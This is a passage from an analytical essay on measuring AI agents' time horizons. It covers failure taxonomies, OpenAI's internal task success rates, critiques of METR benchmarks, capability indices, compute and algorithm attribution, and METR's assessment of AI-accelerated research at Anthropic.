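In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named kinds of failure from 27 papers and regrouped them into six clusters. They concede that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently. A false belief about which software is installed could count as a reasoning error in one study, an environment problem in another and a flawed plan in a third. For example, Zhao, Li and colleagues put unverified assumptions about the task or its environment into one category, which covers 31% of the decisive errors they identified. Rahman and colleagues divide similar mistakes between two families, one for reasoning and one for tools and environment.

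Figures for recovery also depend on what each study counts. They include the results above, the recovery rate from *When to Intervene?* and a figure from *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks:

| Study | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 30.5% | Runs with a mistake that still solved the task |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | 71% | Successful runs that had recovered from an error |
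| *When to Intervene?* | 54.8% | Individual errors from which agents recovered |
| *Claw-Eval* | 8.2% | Repeated failures in which the agent never got past a tool error |

The first two figures are compatible, although they appear to conflict. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' data, about 433 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained an error. Agents therefore succeeded in about 27% of runs with an error, which is close to Rahman's 30.5%. Because the two studies share many runs, this agreement is more a check on their definitions than an independent confirmation.

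### Too few comparisons between generations

Researchers would need to compare several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same definitions of error and recovery, to claim that time horizons have grown because models recover better. The large taxonomies don't provide this comparison, because Rahman and colleagues pooled the results from their models, and the seven models that Zhao, Li and colleagues compared all date from about the same time. METR's table covers only two models, as do the recovery rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

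The available comparisons suggest that models fail at later or subtler parts of a task as they improve. In the security tests, Gemini 2.5 usually failed before it had observed the state of the system, while Gemini 3.7 usually got that far and often failed afterwards. *WorldBench* (2026) applied five categories of failure to models of very different strength. The weakest often ran into the step limit, while the strongest mostly finished and submitted something wrong. This difference resembles the change from GPT-4 to o1, but it is between weak and strong models rather than successive generations.

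The share of failures due to each cause is a poor way to track change between models. Suppose an older model fails 100 tasks, 40 by repeating itself and 60 through bad plans, and its successor fails 35 of the same tasks, 5 by repeating itself and 30 through bad plans. The newer model makes half as many planning failures, but planning's share of the failures rises from 60% to 86%. A reader who saw only the shares would think planning had become a bigger problem.

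The records also go out of date quickly. The agents that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied passed between 19% and 45% of their terminal tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Newer models probably avoid many of the failures in these records, and the tasks they still fail may be difficult for other reasons. Annotators could test this by running old and new models on the same tasks and reporting how many errors each model makes per step and how many of them it undoes.

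## Evidence from real work and from tasks that need judgment

Most of the failed runs described above came from tasks built for testing, with a clear goal and a way to score the result. At work, people give agents whatever needs doing, and the instructions may be vague or the goal impossible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published success rates for tasks their own staff gave to agents. These figures are harder to interpret than benchmark results, but they come from the kind of work that benchmarks are meant to represent.

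### OpenAI's records of its own research

The first figures appeared in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's research staff use coding agents. The tasks came from the staff's ordinary use of agents between January and July, so nobody had chosen them as a test. The staff included people who build infrastructure or manage projects as well as scientists. An AI agent classified each task as successful or not. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need, without timing anyone. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

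Over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help the agent at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI counted as successes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
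| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. The second and fourth figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's summary.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
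| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

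### Testing the constant hazard on real work

The two length ranges allow a simple test of Ord's original model, which assumes a constant hazard. Four-to-eight-hour tasks take twice as long as two-to-four-hour ones, so the model predicts that the success rate on the longer tasks is the square of the rate on the shorter ones, or about 5% for March and 21% for October. The spread of lengths within each range raises these predictions by about a percentage point at most. Agents succeeded at 13% of the longer tasks in March and 35% in October, well above both predictions.

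A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce this result even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that a task with success probability *p* would have probability *p*² if it were twice as long. Across many tasks,

average of *p*² = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

The more the tasks vary in their probability of success, the further the success rate on longer tasks exceeds the simple prediction. For this variation to explain October's 35%, the success probabilities of two-to-four-hour tasks would need a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. That is a wide spread, but METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon imply a standard deviation of about 41 points, if the model succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results varied.

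The published differences between kinds of work could explain part of the gap between the 21% success rate predicted for identical tasks and the 35% observed. If 39% of tasks were like monitoring training runs and the rest were like writing inference code, the average success rate would be 46%. Doubling the length of every task would lower it to 28%, about halfway between the predicted and observed rates. Differences within each kind of work could account for the rest of the gap. This is only an illustration, because the rates by kind of work include tasks of all lengths.

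Other explanations are possible. Researchers may give agents a long task only when it looks unusually suitable. Errors in the estimated human times would put some short tasks among the long ones, which would raise the measured success rate for long tasks. The classifier may also have accepted bad work. If the hazard were constant, the classifier would have had to pass about one failed task in nine to produce March's figures and about one in three to produce October's, so this explanation is less likely for October.

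A Weibull curve through the two success rates has a shape parameter κ of about 0.47 in March and 0.44 in October. As with METR's data, these low values don't show that the risk of failure falls during a task.

### How the horizons moved

The same success rates give a rough estimate of OpenAI's time horizons. The calculation places each range at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones, and draws a curve through both points. Three reasonable choices of curve give these results:

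| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, separate slope for each month | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| METR's curve, same slope in both months | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 7 min | 28 min |
| Weibull | 35 min | 2 h 11 min | 3 min | 10 min |

The 50% horizon roughly tripled or quadrupled in seven months, so it doubled every three and a half to five months. This is similar to METR's doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

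The estimates of the 80% horizon are much less reliable, because they all fall far below the length of the shortest tasks used in the calculation. The horizon grew by only 30% when each month had its own slope, but fourfold when all months shared one. Barry found that a shared slope gave better predictions on METR's tasks, but that may not be true of OpenAI's. Tasks that take people 5 to 30 minutes would give a far better estimate of the 80% horizon than tasks that take several hours.

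### How the choice of tasks can change the trend

These estimates describe the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success between March and October could come from changes in that choice. Suppose that throughout the period agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing inference code. If researchers at first gave them only inference code, and later gave them 39% monitoring tasks and 61% inference code, the average success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

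There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. Between January and August, research and infrastructure code became less dominant in agents' output, while technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work that agents do best in the November data, grew notably. But OpenAI measured the shift in tokens, and a monitoring agent can produce many tokens on a few tasks. The figures also don't show how much of the growth was in tasks that would take people two to eight hours.

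Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them. OpenAI reports that its staff increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each length range also became harder, the success rates would understate how much the agents improved. It is therefore unclear whether the success rates overstate or understate the improvement overall. OpenAI could reduce this bias by recalculating the March success rate with October's mix of work, but only rerunning the same tasks with both months' agents would remove it.

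Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably also biases the sample toward tasks that require less judgment, because it is easier to tell whether an agent launched a training run than whether it chose a worthwhile experiment.

### Work that needs judgment

OpenAI's staff still make most of the important research decisions themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output in the September report. For GPT-6 Astra, the staff who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers also said agents lack research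 taste and produce work that people must check closely before using it on a larger scale.

METR tested judgment more directly in its November 2026 update. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

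Scoring an argument probably takes minutes rather than days, so task length is unlikely to explain the models' poor results. This supports the hypothesis that models fail on long tasks partly because those tasks require more judgment. A model that judges short arguments badly will probably also struggle to choose between research plans, even if it can work for hours without a slip.

The models produced no useful evaluations in the first test, which makes progress hard to measure because designs that were nearly good enough count the same as hopeless ones. METR's researchers also design evaluations professionally, so most people probably couldn't meet their standard either. The test on philosophical arguments includes a human comparison, but what it shows depends on how METR defined a correct score. If the standard came from other people's scores, people may have had an advantage from sharing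 assumptions or tastes that the models lack.

Judgment is hard to train when results are slow or unclear. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the answer in seconds. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Agents can also lack feedback during a task. Rahman and colleagues found that agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven when no error message prompted them. Designing an evaluation around the wrong question is a mistake that produces no error message.

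Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Progress may also be slower where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a condition developers have not recently focused on in training. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change in its growth rate would be hard to detect.

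### Differences between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to kinds of work outside METR's main task collection. METR found similar exponential growth there, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

A difference of that size can represent several years of progress. If one domain's horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's, it needs about ten doublings to reach the other's current level. At 131 days per doubling, that takes a little over three and a half years.

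The horizon can also vary greatly within one organisation. At OpenAI, the odds of success are about 3.8 to 1 for monitoring training runs and 1 to 3 for writing inference code. On METR's curve, if the odds halve each time task length doubles, then having twice the odds at a given length means having twice the horizon. The horizon for monitoring would therefore be about eleven times that for writing inference code if both kinds of task took people equally long. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, however, which would account for some of the difference in success.

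METR found that task length hardly predicts difficulty on some benchmarks, including one with questions about long videos. A two-hour film takes a person much longer to watch than a two-minute clip, but the answer to a question about it may depend on a single scene. If a model can find that scene, a shorter film would be little easier for it.

Time horizons become almost meaningless in such cases. In METR's formula, the horizon is 2^(α/β), where β measures how quickly success falls with length. If a model answered 62% of questions about one-minute videos correctly and β were only 0.05, its 50% horizon would be about 15 hours. With 60% correct, the horizon would be about 4.6 hours. A two-point drop in accuracy would therefore cut the horizon by more than two thirds.

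### When the tests pass but the work isn't good enough

Even in software, agents' measured performance depends heavily on how the evaluator defines success. METR's follow-up work found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. These tests usually check whether code does what the instructions require. Project maintainers also care whether other people can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it will cause problems later.

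In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, according to its list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 76% of the problems would produce acceptable work on about 38%. METR cautions that the agents might do better with more effort to bring out their abilities or with human feedback, which human developers often use to revise their work.

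Stricter scoring could eliminate an agent's time horizon, not just shorten it. If reviewers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, the agent's overall success rate can never exceed 50%, however easy the task. Its 50% horizon would be zero, and it would have no 80% horizon. This would remain true even if the horizon measured by tests kept doubling. For agents to reach a useful horizon under the stricter standard, reviewers would also have to accept a larger share of the solutions that pass the tests.

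It may well rise as models improve, but the March result covers agents at only one point in time, so it can't show how fast. Repeating the maintainers' review with older and newer models would show whether the horizon for acceptable work is growing at the same rate as the horizon for passing tests.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued from the company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam claimed both that the gap between benchmark horizons and real horizons is large and that it is growing.

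For the first claim, Naam compared 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The horizon was about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026.

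Naam also estimated benchmark horizons for newer models from Epoch AI's capabilities index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The estimates were about nine hours, which is 33 times the horizon at OpenAI, and about six hours, which is 41 times the horizon at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

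METR's critics had already suggested reasons for such a gap. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks are all scored automatically, and none involves other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake, and their environments usually stay the same unless the agent changes them. Witkin argues that METR should have headlined its results on the messier half of the tasks, since no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of them. That would have made the models look less capable, though Kwa and colleagues found that models improved similarly on messier and tidier tasks.

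### How much of the gap is real

Some of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on problems in its software. OpenAI's estimates may describe people who already know the company's systems. If so, that difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about two and seven times. Naam acknowledges the problem but puts the difference at up to tenfold, which would leave a gap of at least about three times. The correction is uncertain because OpenAI did not time people on the tasks.

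An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks permission to use a system. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, where the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, this would cut the agent's 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam's adjustment addresses this problem, but small errors in estimating the number of impossible tasks could still make a large difference.

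The size of the gap depends a lot on the success rate, and it is smaller at 50% than at 80%. By the rough estimate above, OpenAI's 50% horizon in October was between two and two and a half hours, about a seventh of METR's 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview. Naam's 80% horizon for OpenAI is about a fifteenth of the Mythos Preview figure at that rate. Both comparisons are between different companies' models, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

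Agents can be useful for tasks longer than their 80% horizon. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Researchers can check an agent's work, redirect it or discard a failed attempt, which makes the agent valuable even when it would often fail on its own. But this supervision takes up people's time, which the success rates don't include.

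Even after these corrections, benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised in a particular job. Maintainers reject much of the code that passes tests, and OpenAI's agents still fail most of the tasks that take four to eight hours. Naam's first claim is therefore a sound warning about how people use the benchmark, but the factors of 33 and 41 are too uncertain to treat as measurements of the gap.

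### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap would delay the effects of progress without slowing it. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but double equally fast, they will reach any given length about five doublings later, or a little under two years at METR's 131-day rate. Naam accepts this reasoning and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

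The second claim matters more for forecasts. Naam argues that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. Four months is a short test. At a 131-day doubling time, the horizon should have grown by a factor of about 1.9, and modest changes in the tasks researchers handed over could hide or imitate growth of that size. The rough estimates above of the October 80% horizon differ by more than that, ranging from 10 to 28 minutes depending on the curve.

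The 50% horizon estimated from OpenAI's longer tasks, by contrast, grew about as fast as METR's trend between March and October. Both results could be correct if agents improved faster on long tasks than on short ones, because the success curve would then flatten and the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. The odds of success rose about 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour ones, which fits this explanation. A more varied mix of tasks could also flatten the curve, even if agents improved equally on all of them.

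The strongest reply to Naam is METR's finding that time horizons can differ widely between domains while growing in similar ways. Real work could be another domain with a low starting point. But the evidence for this reply comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and we still don't know how fast models are improving at tasks that need judgment. Work that combines coding with judgment could follow the benchmark trend for a while, then fall behind once poor judgment causes most of the remaining failures.

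Giving each model the same work would remove the problem of changing assignments. In a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that adapts an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Because everyone had the same task, any difference between the groups can't come from people giving the newer model easier work. However, this design measures how much a model helps a person rather than what it can do alone. A similar experiment could give successive models the same set of real assignments, including some that require judgment, and have reviewers score the results without knowing which model produced them.

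## Which inputs drive the growth, and what that means for forecasts

Forecasters need to know why newer models fail less, because time horizons will keep doubling only while whatever lengthens them keeps growing. Testing old and new models on the same tasks would show how fast models improve, but not why. Hamilton found that models' success curves differ mainly in scale and hardly at all in shape, so an explanation mostly has to account for one number per model.

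Developers have increased at least six inputs that could raise that number. They train models with more computing power (compute) and find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. They use more reinforcement learning, increasingly on longer tasks, and let models do more computation on each task, mainly by reasoning at length before acting. They also build better scaffolds, and their researchers now use AI to help with the research itself.

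### Inputs that rose together

Most of these inputs rose over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency both quadrupled every year while the horizon tripled. The horizon would have grown the same way whether it depended on compute alone, on algorithms alone, or equally on both. We could tell these three cases apart only if one input's growth rate changed. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing in the first case, keep tripling every year in the second, and grow at half its old rate in the third.

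In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But when they arrived in 2024, several things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, models began to write out their reasoning, and each answer took more computation. Plotting scores against release dates can't show how much each change contributed.

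There is even less evidence about scaffolds. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) retested 14 models with new evaluation software, and most of the new time horizon estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. That suggests the software made little difference, but METR changed the tasks at the same time.

### How a capability index works

To attribute progress to an input, researchers first have to measure progress. A time horizon comes from one collection of tasks, while a capability index combines results from many. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, whose method *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. It is an item-response model with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

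logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Unlike the Rasch model, it gives each benchmark its own slope. A steep slope means a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3.

The index can compare models released years apart, such as GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, because models released in between took some of the same tests as each of them.

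Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Differences between scores and changes in their rate of growth are supposed to be meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

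When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days, and METR's figure for models released since 2023 is 131 days. Some of this agreement is luck, since the conversion is rough and METR's figure includes some models that don't reason. Still, the two measures seem to track much the same improvement.

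### General ability and success on agent tasks

If long-task success follows general ability, anything that makes models better overall will lengthen their horizons. If it follows a separate trend, horizons could stall while other abilities improve, or keep growing while other abilities stall.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and the median was still 0.68 for pairs from different fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what this common ranking leaves out. The technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains.

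The first component accounted for about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. The second was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on tests of agents, such as simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

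The first component could be large because a single underlying ability governs performance everywhere. It could also be large because developers work on each ability separately but improve them all at the same time to meet customer demand. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate work, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. If that is right, horizons have grown partly because developers paid for training on long tasks, and other kinds of progress wouldn't automatically lengthen them.

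Claude's time horizons may also follow a separate trend. Anthropic's models gained 13 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which should double the time horizon about 2.6 times. METR's estimates rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours, or 3.6 doublings. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to 5 hours, which would be only 2.3 doublings, so the difference may be noise.

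Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods, including METR's. These correlations therefore can't settle whether long-task success depends on more than general ability. A more informative test would compare models released at about the same time with equal ECI scores, to see whether their horizons differ by more than chance. For now, long-task success appears to follow mostly from general ability, though training aimed at agents may make a smaller contribution.

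### Lewis's objection to the scales

We can say that progress has doubled in speed only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of improvement. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but weak evidence of how much better.

The ECI's spacing between models comes from its assumption that an S-shaped curve links capability to scores. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different spacing. Lewis considers this a minor problem, because the broad picture would look much the same. The bigger problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as reasoning models did. Benchmarks released since then have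 slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Steady progress could therefore have looked like a speed-up when the tests changed.

METR's collection may have a similar join between two kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single actions, and most of the rest need many actions in sequence. If an agent's accuracy on single actions rises from 98% to 99%, its score on the shortest tasks rises by one point, but its success rate on 70-action tasks rises from 24% to about 50%. As models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, the same rate of improvement in single-action accuracy would have raised the overall score faster. Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-ups on the two measures share this cause, in which case they don't corroborate each other.

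Even the size of that speed-up depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates it at 90% on the ECI, starting in April 2024, and 40% on METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

Lewis thinks hours are also a misleading unit, though they look like a better one and mislead in a different way. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one release would have added more than all previous progress in AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. This fits METR's data, in which each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of the tasks.

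The objection matters less for forecasts expressed in hours, because a one-month horizon is a definite claim about a set of tasks, whether or not it represents twice the capability of a two-week horizon. It matters more for claims that progress has doubled in speed, especially if the tests changed between the two periods. However, a single change of tests could explain one speed-up, but explaining later ones the same way would require further changes.

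### Dividing the growth between compute and algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a simple formula:

horizon = *F*(*A* · *C*)

*C* is the compute used to train a model, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling either has the same effect. If *F* is a power law, then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

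where growth means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when *A* · *C* rises by 1%.

To estimate ε, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes, and inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single value of ε, about 0.454, fitted both families well. Ten times the training compute therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. The fit was worse for the largest models, where extra compute seemed to help less.

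METR's trend grew faster than compute alone would explain at this value of ε. The difference implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. With a seven-month doubling time, training compute would have had to grow about 3.9-fold a year to explain the rest of the trend, so the two contributed about equally. The 95% interval for algorithms is very wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. *A* also includes everything that isn't training compute, so reinforcement learning methods, scaffolds and longer reasoning all count as better algorithms.

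Whitfill and colleagues then add an assumption about where better algorithms come from:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*b*) · *E*^λ

*E* is the compute that developers use for experiments, *b* describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/*b* times that of *E*. Developers tend to expand training and experiments together, so both sources of growth end up proportional to total compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do horizons. Adding human labour to the formula, using estimates for OpenAI, changes the drop in horizon growth from 50% to about 45%.

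The evidence from the model families concerns only the value of ε. It doesn't support the second formula, which assumes that research runs short of compute before it runs short of researchers. If labour matters more than the formula assumes and AI can supply it, algorithms could improve faster even if compute grows no faster. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes this possibility.

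### A temporary expansion of reinforcement learning

Compute that grew at a constant rate can't explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024. In METR's updated data, horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven-month rate. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the change to reinforcement learning and expects the faster growth to be temporary.

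Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their training compute. If it uses 1%, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third brings it to about eleven times the original. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute, and any progress that depended on its rapid expansion slows down.

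The best guess in the post was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027, without reversing the earlier gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been on the older trend, or two years ahead of it.

The ECI did not show the slowdown that some readers thought they saw in METR's 80% horizons, which seemed to return to their earlier slope after o3 was released in April 2025. The best ECI score rose by nearly 15 points between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released a year later, which is slightly above the average pace since September 2024. This doesn't refute the argument about reinforcement learning, because another input may have sustained the growth as the expansion of reinforcement learning slowed.

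### More computation per task

The same post mentions Ord's view that inference scaling, meaning more computation each time a model is used, has driven most of the recent growth. If Ord is right, growth should also fall back to its earlier rate, because cost limits inference scaling. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task, and at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper.

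METR has tried to find that point for one kind of research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with contestants and an AI's estimates to work out that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% of extra speed, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

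Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. *CodeTracer* also found that extra steps stopped helping coding agents after a while. A bigger budget therefore helps little once an agent stops generating useful ideas.

These results don't measure how much extra computation contributed to the trend. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use long reasoning, so either may help little without the other. An evaluator could separate their effects by running old and new models with the same computation budget per task and comparing the resulting trend with the usual one.

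### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about AI's help with research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

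Anthropic's version of the ECI gives a more exact figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones. METR warns that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Lewis's objection also applies, since Anthropic chose most of the tests.

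Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. The ratio falls to about 1.5 if the second period runs to late July, because Claude Opus 5 didn't beat Fable 5's score. Anthropic also started the second period about three points behind OpenAI, so part of its gain was catching up. The scores therefore support a speed-up at Anthropic, but a slightly smaller one, and they show no similar change in the best score across all developers.

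METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though it is very uncertain about this figure, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI raised the rate of progress from 1 to about 1.7, and everything else added 0.2. METR's account is hard to reconcile with a model in which compute alone determines the rate of progress. However, its statement about compute covers only training, so faster growth in compute for experiments could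 account for some of the speed-up not due to AI.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Kwa explains that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, if a research project is half coding and half waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times as fast cuts the project to 54% of its old time, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate.

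Most of this help went to human researchers. METR found few fully autonomous contributions, which fits the agents' modest results on the NanoGPT speedrun. However, it saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered the detailed description of the data and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers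 go faster. McCandlish also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

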